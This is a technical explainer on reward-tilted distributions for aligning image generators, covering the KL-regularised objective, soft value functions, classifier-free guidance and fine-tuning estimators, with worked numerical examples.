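# Reward-tilted target distributions in the alignment of image generators

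## What does it mean to tilt an image generator's distribution by a reward?

A text-to-image generator turns a written prompt into a picture, and it does so at random: run the same prompt twice and two different pictures come out. A trained generator therefore defines, for each prompt, a probability distribution over images. This is the base distribution p(x_0), where x_0 stands for a finished image. Developers rarely leave it alone. A generator learns to imitate its training images, and people like some of those far better than others, so developers attach a reward r(x_0), a number that scores an image and usually stands in for human preference, and try to make high-scoring images more common. The reward-tilted distribution, or the tilt, is the usual way of stating what they are aiming for:

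p_λ(x_0) = p(x_0) exp(λ r(x_0)) / Z_λ, where Z_λ = E_p[exp(λ r(x_0))].

The inverse temperature λ sets how strongly the reward reweights the base distribution. The constant Z_λ makes the probabilities add up to one.

Many methods that look unrelated share this aim. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, treat many techniques for steering a trained model as approximations of this distribution. *WTF?!* (2026) describes sampling from the tilted distribution as the prevailing formulation of fine-tuning, and *Noise Hypernetworks* (2025) adopts the same target for distilled generators, which need only a few steps per image. Uehara and colleagues write 1/α for the λ used here, and many others write 1/β.

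### From noise to an image

Most current image generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow-matching models. Both start from a process that turns images into noise by mixing a training image x_0 with Gaussian noise ε of the same size, giving x_t = a_t x_0 + σ_t ε. At t = 0 the mixture is the clean image, and at t = T it is pure noise. Flow matching commonly uses a straight line, x_t = (1 − t) x_0 + t ε, with t running from 0 to 1, as described in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

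A neural network is then trained to undo the mixing. Given x_t and t, it predicts the clean image, the noise, or (in flow matching) the difference ε − x_0, and any of these predictions can be converted into the others using x_t and t. Many clean images could have produced the same noisy one, and a network trained with squared error to predict the clean image learns their average, weighted by how probable each is given x_t. This is the posterior mean E[x_0 | x_t], often called the Tweedie estimate. At high noise it looks blurry because it averages many different images.

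Learning to denoise amounts to learning the score, the gradient of the log density of noisy images, s_t(x_t) = ∇ log p_t(x_t). The score points in the direction in which a small change makes a noisy image more probable. The two quantities determine each other:

E[x_0 | x_t] = (x_t + σ_t² s_t(x_t)) / a_t.

The 2025 monograph *The Principles of Diffusion Models* identifies the score as the only unknown in the equation that reverses the noising process. A generator that has the score can sample pure noise x_T and use the equation to turn it into an image.

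A stochastic sampler adds fresh noise at every step, while a deterministic sampler adds none, so the initial noise x_T fixes the image. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal et al., 2024) describes both as members of one family, in which the sampler can add any amount of noise if it compensates with an extra drift term along the score that grows with the square of the noise level. With an exact score and small enough steps, every member of the family has the same distribution of noisy images at each t and ends at the same p(x_0). The members differ in how strongly x_0 depends on x_T, which doesn't matter for sampling from the base distribution but matters a great deal for tilting it. Under a deterministic sampler, all the randomness is in x_T, so tilting the images requires changing either the distribution of x_T or the map from x_T to x_0.

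Image generators usually sample in a compressed latent space, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. *Test-Time Scaling of Text-to-Image Flow Matching Models with Noise-Rejuvenated Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) sets up the tilt this way, with a reward that scores the decoded image against the generator's prompt. The base distribution is that of the whole pipeline's output, including its flaws, so it may differ from the distribution of the training data.

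### Rewards learned from human choices

Some rewards are hand-written rules, but most are neural networks trained on choices between pairs of images. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) describes how Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset with over 500,000 examples in its first version, was collected. Users of a web page typed prompts, looked at several generated images and marked the one they preferred, or declared a tie. *PosterReward* (2026) puts a later dataset, HPDv3, at 1.17 million comparisons, and *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports a reward model trained on around 5 million vote pairs covering more than 100 generators.

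The standard way to turn choices into a number is the Bradley–Terry model. It takes the probability that a person prefers image a to image b, for the same prompt, to be

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))),

and training adjusts r until the observed choices are as probable as possible. Only differences in reward enter this formula. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes no prediction, and it does not change the tilt either, since Z_λ absorbs it. The scale does matter. On the Bradley–Terry scale a gap of one point means that people choose the better image about 73 per cent of the time, odds of e to 1, and a tilt with λ = 1 multiplies the relative odds of generating that image by the same factor e. Many reward networks put out scores on some other scale. Since only the product λr enters the tilt, a value of λ quoted without the reward's scale tells the reader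 nothing, and nobody can compare λ = 5 under one reward model with λ = 5 under another.

These rewards predict human preferences only roughly. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, tested widely used reward models on held-out human choices from the ImageReward dataset, where guessing scores 50 per cent. PickScore agreed with people 61.6 per cent of the time, ImageReward 65.1, HPSv2 65.7 and HPSv3 66.8. Some of the shortfall must come from people disagreeing with one another. But disagreement over taste can't explain the errors in another of their tests, which held the image fixed and varied the caption to see whether the models could tell a right description from a wrong one. On Winoground, whose captions mention the same things in different arrangements, the first three models scored between 54 and 57 per cent. HPSv3 reached 66.9,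 well below the 83.4 of the general vision-language model it was built from. Because the tilt takes r as given, a sampler that matches the tilted distribution perfectly also reproduces these errors, and increasing λ enlarges them.

### Why this formula and not another

Reweighting by an exponential may look arbitrary. It follows from a plain demand: raise the average reward, but pay for every departure from the base. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence sets the price. For a candidate distribution q,

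KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[log(q(x_0) / p(x_0))].

KL(q‖p) is zero only when q and p coincide, and it is infinite if q produces images that p never produces. It is not symmetric in q and p. Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, interprets it in terms of how efficiently one can encode samples from q using p as the reference. It also bounds how much the probability of any event can differ between q and p, by at most the square root of KL(q‖p)/2.

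The demand is then to find the q that maximises

J(q) = E_q[r(x_0)] − (1/λ) KL(q ‖ p), with λ > 0.

The proof that the tilt is the answer takes two lines, and Lu gives it in this form. Write out the divergence from q to the tilt by substituting the definition of p_λ:

KL(q ‖ p_λ) = KL(q ‖ p) − λ E_q[r(x_0)] + log Z_λ.

Divide by λ and rearrange:

E_q[r(x_0)] − (1/λ) KL(q ‖ p) = (1/λ) log Z_λ − (1/λ) KL(q ‖ p_λ).

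The left side is J(q). On the right, the first term does not depend on q, and the second is never positive and is zero only when q = p_λ, so the tilt p_λ is the unique maximiser. This argument requires Z_λ to be finite, which holds whenever the reward has an upper bound.

The identity also shows that, for any distribution q a method produces, J(q) falls short of its maximum by exactly (1/λ) KL(q ‖ p_λ), so the shortfall measures q's distance from the target. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, uses a closely related identity to show that, among all distributions with a given average reward, the tilt that attains this average has the smallest KL divergence from the base. Dymetman also traces the formula's history. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, control theorists reached it in the 2000s, and researchers fine-tuning language models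 largely rediscovered it.

Conditioning on a label is a special case of reward tilting. If the reward is log p(y | x_0), the log probability that a classifier assigns to the label y given the image x_0, and λ = 1, then the tilted distribution is proportional to p(x_0) p(y | x_0). By Bayes' rule, this is p(x_0 | y), the distribution of images given the label.

Measuring closeness to the original distribution differently leads to a different target. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026) point out in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* that no measure of closeness is canonical, and that using a transport distance instead of KL moves each image towards higher reward rather than reweighting existing images.

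### One prompt, three kinds of image

Suppose a prompt yields three kinds of image, A, B and C, which the base model produces with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Every A image has a reward of 0, every B image has a reward of 1, and every C image has a reward of 2 because people like C best.

At λ = 1, the reward multiplies the three probabilities by 1, e and e², giving weights of 0.600, 0.815 and 0.739. Dividing each weight by their sum, Z = 2.154, gives the tilted probabilities. The table shows this case and three others. Its last column gives the chance that two independent images are of the same kind, a simple measure of how little variety there is.

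| λ | A | B | C | Mean reward | KL to base (nats) | Chance of same kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.279 | 0.379 | 0.343 | 1.06 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.013 | 0.128 | 0.859 | 1.85 | 1.69 | 0.75 |
| ∞ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 | 1 |

The top row is the base distribution, since exp(0) = 1. Under the objective J with λ = 1, the base scores its mean reward, 0.50, because it has no penalty for departing from itself. A generator that produced only C would score 2 − 2.30 = −0.30. The tilted distribution scores 1.06 − 0.30, which is 0.77 when computed from unrounded values, and every other distribution scores lower.

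The bottom row shows that as λ grows without bound, all the probability goes to the images with the highest reward. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that this maximum is over images the base can produce, so no λ brings in an image to which the base gives probability zero. If A also had a reward of 2, it would tie with C, and the limit would contain A and C in their original ratio of six to one. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that under training with a KL penalty, equally rewarded best answers keep the relative frequencies they had at the start.

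### Diversity lost to the target and diversity lost on the way

At λ = 3 about six images in seven are C, and A turns up once in 78. These are the exact probabilities, so sampler error plays no part. The tilt is exponential and multiplies the relative odds of any two images by exp(λ × the difference in reward). Compared with the base, λ = 1 therefore favours C over A by a factor of about 7, and λ = 3 by a factor of about 400. A large λ also magnifies small differences in reward. If two images differ by 0.1 on the Bradley–Terry scale, people prefer the higher-reward image only 52.5% of the time, yet at λ = 50 the tilt shifts the odds in its favour by a factor of nearly 150.

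The average reward E[r] doesn't encourage diversity either, because it scores images one at a time, so ten near-copies score as well as ten different images of equal reward. Only the KL term keeps the distribution spread out, and a large λ reduces that term's relative weight. Passaro and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the distribution as a whole, for example on its distance from the base in some feature space. The optimum keeps the exponential form, but with a reward that depends on what else the generator produces.

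A larger λ can also increase variety. In the example, the chance that two images are of the same kind falls from 0.46 to 0.34 at λ = 1, because the reward favours the rarer kinds and a mild tilt makes the three more equally likely. The effect on diversity depends on both the base and the reward.

Samplers and training procedures add losses of their own. Suppose a method that aims for λ = 1 produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80. Its mean reward is 1.75, against 1.06 for the exact target, so a comparison on reward alone would rank it first. But its J is 0.31, against 0.77 for the target, and its chance of producing the same kind twice is 0.665. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), a study of language models, splits a model's excess concentration over a human reference into the part that comes from the objective's optimum and the part that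 comes from estimation and optimisation. The same split works here with the base as the reference. The excess is 0.665 − 0.460 = 0.205, of which the target accounts for −0.122 and the method for +0.327, so the method causes all of the lost diversity. A perfect sampler at λ = 3 has an excess of 0.29, all of it due to the target.

The two losses need different remedies. Lowering λ or changing the reward fixes the first. The second needs a better sampler or better training, and some of its causes are known. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one in fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, where the model trains on images it has just generated. The KL penalty acts only on images in the batch, so once A stops appearing, training has no signal to restore it, even if the target gives it 28 per cent. *Are we really tilting?* (2026) finds another in guidance, which steers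 a sampler by the gradient of the reward. The paper proves, for Gaussian distributions, that a crude estimate of future reward is enough to concentrate the images within each kind too far towards high reward. Earlier work had blamed over-optimised images on the complexity of the reward networks or on biases from training.

Liu and colleagues call the collapse a curse of the whole paradigm, but their formula doesn't support a claim that strong. A point mass is the optimum only in the limit of infinite λ, and only if a single image has the highest reward. They also plot the spread of image features shrinking steadily during training, but the spread would also shrink in a model moving correctly towards a sharp tilt, so the plot can't distinguish this from collapse.

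### Three things to ask of each method

The tilt is easy to compute by hand for three kinds of image, but nobody can sum over all possible images to get Z_λ. A sampler also has to act on half-finished images, whose reward it can only anticipate through the soft value function, the log of the expected exponentiated reward of the images that a noisy image may still become. Every practical method therefore approximates the tilt, and three questions distinguish these approximations.

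A method is asymptotically exact if its output distribution approaches the reward-tilted distribution as its resources (particles, steps, training) grow without bound. If it approaches a different distribution, more computation only brings it closer to the wrong target.

The simplest method that is exact in the limit of many draws samples images from the base and resamples them with weights exp(λ r(x_0)). As the number of draws grows, the resampled distribution approaches the tilted one. In practice, compute limits the number of draws. With eight draws in the running example, 43 per cent of batches contain no C, and reweighting cannot add one.

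The same eight-image method can also do badly on diversity, measured against the tilt at the same λ rather than the base. At λ = 3, a single C in the batch outweighs a typical handful of A and B together, so most of the output is copies of one picture.

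## What must a sampler know about a half-finished image to reach the tilt?

Reweighting finished images uses most of the compute on images that receive almost no weight. A sampler that acts earlier can avoid much of this waste, but it has to favour each noisy image by exactly the right amount to keep the target unchanged.

### The soft value

The soft value puts this amount on a log scale:

V_t(x_t) = log E[exp(λ r(x_0)) | x_t].

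The expectation is over the clean images x_0 that could have produced x_t, each weighted by its probability given x_t under the base distribution. At t = 0 only one image remains, so V_0 = λ r. Many papers divide V_t by λ to express it in units of reward.

For the prompt with three kinds of image, suppose one noisy image is certain to become B and a second is equally likely to become A or C. Both have an expected reward of 1, but the second has a higher soft value because the exponential gives the chance of C far more weight than the average reward does. At λ = 1 the second image's soft value is log((1 + e²)/2) = 1.43, against 1 for the first. At λ = 3 the values are 5.31 and 3, so the tilt raises the odds of the second image over the first by a factor of ten.

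The exact role of V_t follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose someone had perfect samples from the tilt and added noise to them up to level t. The density of the noisy images would be

p_{λ,t}(x_t) = (1/Z_λ) ∫ p(x_0) exp(λ r(x_0)) p(x_t | x_0) dx_0.

Bayes' rule replaces p(x_0) p(x_t | x_0) by p_t(x_t) p(x_0 | x_t). The factor p_t(x_t) comes out of the integral, and what stays inside is the expectation that defines V_t. Hence

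p_{λ,t}(x_t) = p_t(x_t) exp(V_t(x_t)) / Z_λ.

At every noise level the tilted distribution is the base distribution reweighted by the exponential of the soft value. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient removes Z_λ:

∇ log p_{λ,t}(x_t) = s_t(x_t) + ∇V_t(x_t).

The pretrained model already supplies the score s_t, so the sampler needs only the gradient of the soft value to correct it. A sampler that starts from pure noise and uses the corrected score produces samples from the tilt, whether or not it adds fresh noise. Potaptchik, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) write out both versions in *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment*. They also point out that steering a frozen model and fine-tuning it require the same correction, which steering computes during generation and fine-tuning stores in the weights.

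The relation between the score and the posterior mean from the previous section gives the correction a concrete meaning. If E_λ denotes an average under the tilt, then

∇V_t(x_t) = (a_t / σ_t²) (E_λ[x_0 | x_t] − E[x_0 | x_t]).

The correction points from the base model's average over possible finished images towards the same average with each image reweighted by exp(λ r).

### One step at a time, and where to start

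Real samplers move in steps, and the soft value at one step determines the soft value at the step before:

exp(V_t(x_t)) = E[exp(V_{t−1}(x_{t−1})) | x_t].

This recursion holds because averaging over all the endings of x_t is the same as averaging over the possible next states and, from each of them, over its endings. Uehara and colleagues use it to write the exact tilted step, which reweights the base model's own step:

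p_λ(x_{t−1} | x_t) = p(x_{t−1} | x_t) exp(V_{t−1}(x_{t−1}) − V_t(x_t)).

When the steps are small and Gaussian, this reweighting amounts to shifting the mean of each step by ∇V_t times the variance of the step's noise.

Multiplying the tilted steps together shows what a whole run of the sampler does. Every intermediate soft value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, and the probability of a path from x_T to x_0 equals its probability under the base model times

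exp(λ r(x_0) − V_T(x_T)).

The target weight is exp(λ r(x_0)) / Z_λ. To remove the leftover V_T(x_T), the sampler must also tilt the initial noise by drawing x_T in proportion to p(x_T) exp(V_T(x_T)). Uehara and colleagues mention this only in a remark, but skipping it changes the result. V_T equals log Z_λ for every x_T only when the finished image is independent of the initial noise, and in that case ordinary Gaussian noise is the right start.

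Whether x_0 and x_T are independent depends on the sampler, since the expectation in the recursion runs over the final images that the sampler can reach. Each step of a deterministic sampler has only one possible outcome, so reweighting steps has no effect and the whole tilt must come from the choice of x_T. At the other extreme, the memoryless noise schedule adds so much fresh noise that x_0 is independent of x_T. Potaptchik and colleagues choose the noise level at which the sampler's final images from any x_t have the same distribution as in the noising process. Pure noise carries no information about the clean image in that process, so V_T is constant. Between these extremes, a sampler that adds a little fresh noise and starts from an untilted x_T misses the target, and the same bias appears in fine-tuning.

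The corrected score avoids the difficulty because its V_t is defined by the noising process, whichever sampler uses it. A deterministic sampler with the corrected score can start from ordinary Gaussian noise, and the correction changes the map from x_T to x_0.

### Two approximations inside the plug-in estimate

Nobody can compute V_t exactly for a real generator. The substitute that needs the least compute is the plug-in estimate λ r(E[x_0 | x_t]), which is λ times the reward of the model's one-step prediction of the clean image. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (Jain, Sareen et al., 2025) separates the estimate's two approximations. The first replaces the log of the average exponentiated reward with λ times the average reward, and the second replaces the average reward with the reward of the average image.

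A Gaussian example shows how much damage each does. Let the base distribution be N(0, 1) and let a_t² + σ_t² = 1. The noisy x_t then also has distribution N(0, 1), and given x_t, the clean x_0 is normal with mean a_t x_t and variance σ_t². For the linear reward r = x_0,

V_t = λ a_t x_t + λ² σ_t² / 2.

The plug-in estimate is λ a_t x_t. It misses a term that does not depend on x_t, so its gradient is exact.

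Now take r = −x_0²/2, which favours values near zero and turns the tilt into N(0, 1/(1 + λ)). The Gaussian integral gives

V_t = −λ a_t² x_t² / (2(1 + λσ_t²)) − ½ log(1 + λσ_t²),

∇V_t = −λ a_t² x_t / (1 + λσ_t²).

The plug-in gradient is −λ a_t² x_t, which is 1 + λσ_t² times the exact gradient. This factor rises from 1 for a clean image to 1 + λ at pure noise, so at λ = 3 the plug-in gradient is up to four times too large. Using the plug-in amounts to assuming that a noisy value far from zero has only one possible clean value, when many of its possible clean values are near zero and the exponential gives those the most weight. The absolute difference between the two gradients is largest at intermediate noise, because both shrink to zero as a_t does. For λ = 3 the difference peaks at σ_t² = 1/3, where the plug-in gradient is −2x_t and the exact one is −x_t.

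The average reward given x_t is −(a_t² x_t² + σ_t²)/2, and λ times its gradient is again −λ a_t² x_t. So in this example, replacing the average reward with the reward of the average adds no error. The whole error comes from using the average reward in place of the soft value, so even a perfect estimate of the average reward would leave the same error.

Kim (2026), in *VaLoP*, gives a general formula for the error that the plug-in makes against the average reward:

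plug-in gradient − gradient of the average = −(a_t / σ_t²) Cov[x_0, r(x_0) − r̄(x_0) | x_t],

with both gradients taken before multiplying by λ and r̄ the straight-line approximation to r at the predicted image. The error vanishes for linear rewards and can be large when x_t may still become several distinct kinds of image.

Even when the reward is linear, the plug-in is not exact for the soft value in general. Let the base distribution put probability one half on x_0 = −1 and one half on x_0 = +1, with r = x_0, and write u = a_t x_t / σ_t². The exact gradient with respect to u is tanh(u + λ) − tanh(u), while the plug-in gives λ(1 − tanh²(u)). At λ = 3 and u = 0, where both endings are equally likely, the exact gradient is 0.995 and the plug-in gives 3, about three times too much. At u = −2, where x_t has a 98 per cent chance of ending at −1, the exact gradient is 1.73 and the plug-in gives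 0.21, about an eighth of the correct value. The tilted distribution puts 99.8 per cent of its probability on +1, so the gradient matters most at points like this, which would otherwise probably end at −1.

Jain and colleagues trained a diffusion model on a two-dimensional mixture and compared its one-step predictions with the original data. The predictions were accurate at low noise and close to random at the highest noise, so Jain and colleagues conclude that value estimates at that noise level are essentially random too. The comparison overstates the case a little, because even a perfect posterior mean lies far from the original point when x_t carries almost no information about it.

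### Rollouts, value networks and flow maps

The direct way to estimate the soft value is to finish the image several times from x_t, score the results and average exp(λ r). With a suitable stochastic sampler, this Monte Carlo estimate converges to the soft value as the number of rollouts grows. Potaptchik and colleagues use the same rollouts to estimate ∇V_t by subtracting the plain average image from the reward-weighted average, as in the formula above. This method does not require the gradient of the reward.

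Estimates of the soft value from a few rollouts can vary widely. Suppose x_t has a 10 per cent chance of becoming C and otherwise becomes A. At λ = 3 its soft value is log(0.9 + 0.1e⁶) = 3.72. With four rollouts, the estimate is 0 about 66 per cent of the time, when none ends at C, and 4.62 when exactly one does. Four rollouts at every step of a 50-step sampler also add about 5,000 network evaluations to the original 50.

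Two proposals reduce the compute needed for rollouts. Jain and colleagues keep every rollout in a tree and use the recursion to pass the final rewards back to the noisy states that led to them, so that later samples benefit from earlier ones. They prove that the samples converge to the tilt as the number of rollouts goes to infinity. On the small image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, their sampler matched the image quality of the best competing method with up to ten times less compute. Potaptchik and colleagues instead train a network that maps x_t and a fresh noise vector to a finished image in one step, with different noise vectors giving different plausible images. On ImageNet, one sample steered this way scored higher than the best of 1,000 unsteered samples on several rewards, using a fraction of the compute. However, this comparison measures how well a method finds high-reward images and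 gives little evidence of whether it samples the tilt.

Learning a value network moves the computation from sampling to training. Uehara and colleagues describe two ways to train it. One regresses exp(λ r(x_0)) on x_t, and the other uses the recursion to train the network at level t on its own predictions at level t − 1. Regressing the exponential is awkward when λ is large because the targets span a wide range. In the three-kind example, they run from 1 to 403 at λ = 3.

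*Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) trains on the plain reward instead of the exponential because this made training more stable. The method joins the early layers of a frozen image generator, which can process noisy inputs, to the later layers of an existing reward model. A linear fit finds the pair of layers whose internal features match best. A short run then trains the joined network to predict, from a noisy image, the score that the reward model gives to the clean one. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an openly available generator, this took about 10 GPU-hours at a resolution of 512 × 512. The original HPSv3 agreed with human choices in the HPDv2 dataset 85.5 per cent of the time on clean images. The stitched version agreed 84.5 per cent of the time at σ_t = 0.5 and 75.7 per cent at σ_t = 0.9.

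When guiding the same generator towards HPSv2, the stitched gradient cut the time per image from 52.8 to 16.5 seconds and peak memory from 56.4 to 26.0 gigabytes, because it skips the backward pass through the full denoiser and the image decoder. It also reached a slightly higher HPSv2 score than the plug-in, 0.348 against 0.335. The ImageReward scores are more informative because neither method optimised them. The unguided generator scored 0.95, the plug-in 0.96 and the stitched network 1.22. In fine-tuning, the network lets training stop at a noisy image and skip the rest of the run. With this change, DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement-learning method, needed 85 GPU-hours instead of 192 to reach nearly the same scores. For DRaFT, which backpropagates the reward through the last sampling steps, the time fell by about a quarter, and accuracy rose from 0.53 to 0.69 on GenEval, a benchmark that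 checks whether an image contains the objects its prompt asks for.

None of the experiments behind these reward gains measured the distance to the tilt. The network converges to the average reward given x_t, which agrees with the soft value only when λr varies little among the possible endings. In the Gaussian example, a perfectly trained network would still be off by the full factor 1 + λσ_t². Kim identifies a second source of error. Stitched models train on dataset images with an empty prompt, while the generator samples images for a particular prompt, and the two sets of possible endings differ most at high noise. Kim tested this with single guided steps at different noise levels on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Both the plug-in and the stitched gradient raised HPSv2 less than half as much at high noise as at low noise. This fits the analysis but doesn't confirm it, because nobody knows how much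 an exact gradient would have raised HPSv2 at each level.

The remaining approach uses a flow map, a network that jumps directly to the point where the deterministic sampler would end. *Test-time scaling of diffusions with flow maps* (2025) finds that flow-map predictions are far closer to the finished image than the blurry one-step estimate. *How to Guide Your Flow* (2026) reports only one or two network evaluations per guided step. But a sharper prediction need not give a better gradient. Potaptchik and colleagues observe that a deterministic map returns a single endpoint, while the soft value depends on the whole distribution of possible endpoints.

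In the Gaussian example, the base and noise have the same variance, so the deterministic sampler leaves x_t unchanged and the flow-map estimate is λ r(x_t). For r = −x_0²/2, the gradient of this estimate is −λ x_t, which is too strong by a factor of (1 + λσ_t²) / a_t². This factor grows without limit as x_t approaches pure noise. The table gives the pull towards zero at x_t = 1 and λ = 3.

| Estimator | σ_t² = 0.9 | σ_t² = 0.5 | σ_t² = 0.1 | Random error | Work per guided step |
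|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact ∇V_t | 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.08 | none | not available for real generators |
| Plug-in | 0.30 | 1.50 | 2.70 | none | backward pass through denoiser, decoder and reward model |
| Many rollouts | tends to 0.08 | tends to 0.60 | tends to 2.08 | large, grows with λ | many completed images |
| Ideal network for the average reward | 0.30 | 1.50 | 2.70 | none after training | one backward pass through the value network |
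| Flow map | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | none | one or two network evaluations and a backward pass |

*How to Guide Your Flow* includes a variant that rescales the gradient to the size of the model's velocity. This prevents the blow-up, but the guidance strength no longer corresponds to any particular λ.

Kim's own method moves part of the way towards the predicted clean image, evaluates a value network at that less noisy point and backpropagates the gradient through the generator to x_t. It reduces to the ordinary value network if it doesn't move at all and to the plug-in if it moves all the way. On text-to-image models, it worked best at points with 60 to 80 per cent of the current noise level. Because it estimates the gradient of the average reward, it still has the error that averaging introduces at large λ.

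### Fine-tuning as regression onto the same gradient

A developer who would rather not estimate ∇V_t for every image can train the model to output the corrected score. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, show that many fine-tuning methods with quite different derivations do this. Up to weights and an optional penalty that keeps the model close to its previous version, they minimise

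E ‖s_θ(x_t) − (s_t(x_t) + γ_t ĝ_t(x_t))‖²,

where s_θ is the score of the model in training, ĝ_t is an estimate of ∇V_t and γ_t is a weight that depends on the noise level. The list includes policy-gradient methods, DRaFT and Adjoint Matching. It excludes DPO, which learns from stored preference pairs. The formula also exposes a quiet change of target. If γ_t differs from 1, the best possible model doesn't have the tilt's score, even with a perfect ĝ_t. Adjoint Matching and plain policy gradients with a KL penalty use γ_t = 1, but several popular variants do not.

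The methods differ mainly in their estimator ĝ_t. First-order estimators differentiate the reward of a predicted image. They have low variance, but at high noise they have the same bias as the plug-in. Zeroth-order estimators need only reward scores. They run the sampler to the end, multiply the reward by the random noise that the step added, and divide by the size of that noise. Lee and colleagues prove that these estimators are unbiased, but the proof averages over the optimally tilted process, which a model in training has not yet reached. Zeroth-order estimators also have high variance at low noise, because the step adds very little noise and dividing by its size magnifies random variation in the rollout.

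Lee and colleagues measured both kinds of error on a two-dimensional mixture with a known ∇V_t. With few samples, a biased estimator using partial rollouts could beat an unbiased one using full rollouts for the same amount of computation. Subtracting the batch's average reward reduced the error with no extra computation.

Existing methods tend to mask these weaknesses by shrinking γ_t where their estimators are least accurate. Lee and colleagues instead reallocated compute or changed the estimator. For first-order methods, they took the reward gradient at the finished image and restored the weight on the high-noise steps, which made the reward rise faster while keeping the KL divergence competitive. This estimator is also an approximation because it omits the derivative of the finished image with respect to x_t, which would require backpropagating through the whole sampler.

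For zeroth-order methods, the best allocation of rollouts across noise levels depended on the reward. Optimising an aesthetic score worked best with extra rollouts at low noise, where the variance is highest. GenEval depends on the layout and identity of objects, which the sampler settles early, so there the extra rollouts went to the high-noise steps. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with this allocation reached a GenEval score of 0.97 using an estimated one fifth of the training compute of TempFlow-GRPO, an earlier policy-gradient method. Lee and colleagues lacked the compute to rerun TempFlow-GRPO, so they based the estimate on points read from its published figure and could not compare how far the two models had moved from the base. Because GenEval was also the training reward, the score shows that the method optimised the reward more efficiently, but not how close either model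 came to the tilt.

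## Does guidance sample from the tilt?

Guidance adds a term to the generator's score at every sampling step without changing its weights. If that term were ∇V_t, the gradient of the soft value, the sampler would sample from the tilt. The common forms of guidance use a term that is easier to compute, and they don't sample from the tilt even when every network is perfect and the steps are infinitely small.

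### Guidance as a change to the score

The older form steers a generator towards a label c, such as "cat". Classifier guidance needs a second network that estimates, from a noisy image, the probability p_t(c | x_t) that the image carries the label. The sampler then follows

∇ log p_t(x_t) + γ ∇ log p_t(c | x_t),

where p_t(x_t) is the density of noisy images of every kind and γ is the guidance strength. At γ = 1 this is exact. The probability that a noisy image carries the label is the average of that probability over the clean images it may become, so log p_t(c | x_t) is the soft value for the reward log p(c | x_0) at λ = 1.

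Classifier-free guidance (CFG) gets rid of the classifier. By Bayes' rule, the classifier's gradient equals the difference between two scores, one that takes account of the prompt c and one that ignores it, and a single network can learn both. The sampler follows

∇ log p_t(x_t) + γ [∇ log p_t(x_t | c) − ∇ log p_t(x_t)].

Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary sampling for the prompt. Developers nearly always set γ higher because unguided images tend to look incoherent and ignore parts of the prompt (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024, *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*).

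For clean images, the same combination of scores belongs to the distribution p(x_0 | c)^γ p(x_0)^(1−γ), up to a constant. Rearranged, this is

p(x_0 | c) exp((γ − 1) [log p(x_0 | c) − log p(x_0)]).

CFG is therefore meant to sample from a reward-tilted distribution. The base distribution is the generator's distribution for the prompt, the reward is log p(x_0 | c) − log p(x_0), and λ = γ − 1. This reward involves no human judgement; it is high for images that the prompt makes much more probable and low for images that would be common anyway.

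### Where the error comes in

A sampler can draw from a target distribution by following the score of the noised target at each noise level. CFG instead adds noise to the conditional and unconditional distributions and then raises them to powers, which gives a different result from tilting first and then adding noise.

Starting from the distribution without a prompt, the tilt's soft value is log E[p(c | x_0)^γ | x_t], while guidance uses γ log E[p(c | x_0) | x_t]. The difference is that the tilt raises the probabilities to the power γ before averaging them, and guidance does so afterward. Suppose a noisy image is equally likely to become a picture that certainly fits the prompt and one that certainly doesn't. At γ = 7.5 its soft value is log 0.5 = −0.69, but guidance uses 7.5 × log 0.5 = −5.20. Relative to a noisy image that is already sure to fit, guidance therefore makes this one about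 90 times less probable than the tilt does, which pushes the sampler to commit early to images that fit.

### The error in one dimension

Bradley and Nakkiran construct a case that can be solved exactly. Without a prompt, x_0 is normal with mean 0 and variance 2, written N(0, 2). With the prompt, it is N(0, 1). Multiplying the powers of these two densities gives the tilt N(0, 2/(γ + 1)).

Let the noising process add noise of variance v without shrinking the image. The two noisy distributions are then N(0, 2 + v) and N(0, 1 + v), and the guided score is −h(v) x, with

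h(v) = γ/(1 + v) − (γ − 1)/(2 + v).

The score of the noised tilt is −x / (v + 2/(γ + 1)). At γ = 2, the guided score matches it for clean images and for nearly pure noise. At noise levels in between, guidance pulls too strongly towards zero, by up to 11 per cent.

This modest excess accumulates over the run. As the noise variance falls from T to zero, the deterministic sampler multiplies the sample variance by exp(−∫h(v) dv), which equals (1 + T)^(−γ) (2 + T)^(γ−1) 2^(1−γ). The initial variance is T, so for large T the final variance is 2^(1−γ). The stochastic sampler has twice the drift and adds fresh noise throughout, and a similar integral gives (2 − 2^(2−2γ)) / (2γ − 1). Both results match the formulas in the paper. The table gives the final variances, including those at γ = 7.5, a setting used with real generators.

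| Guidance γ | Tilt | Stochastic sampler | Deterministic sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.667 (2/3) | 0.583 (7/12) | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.3875 | 0.250 |
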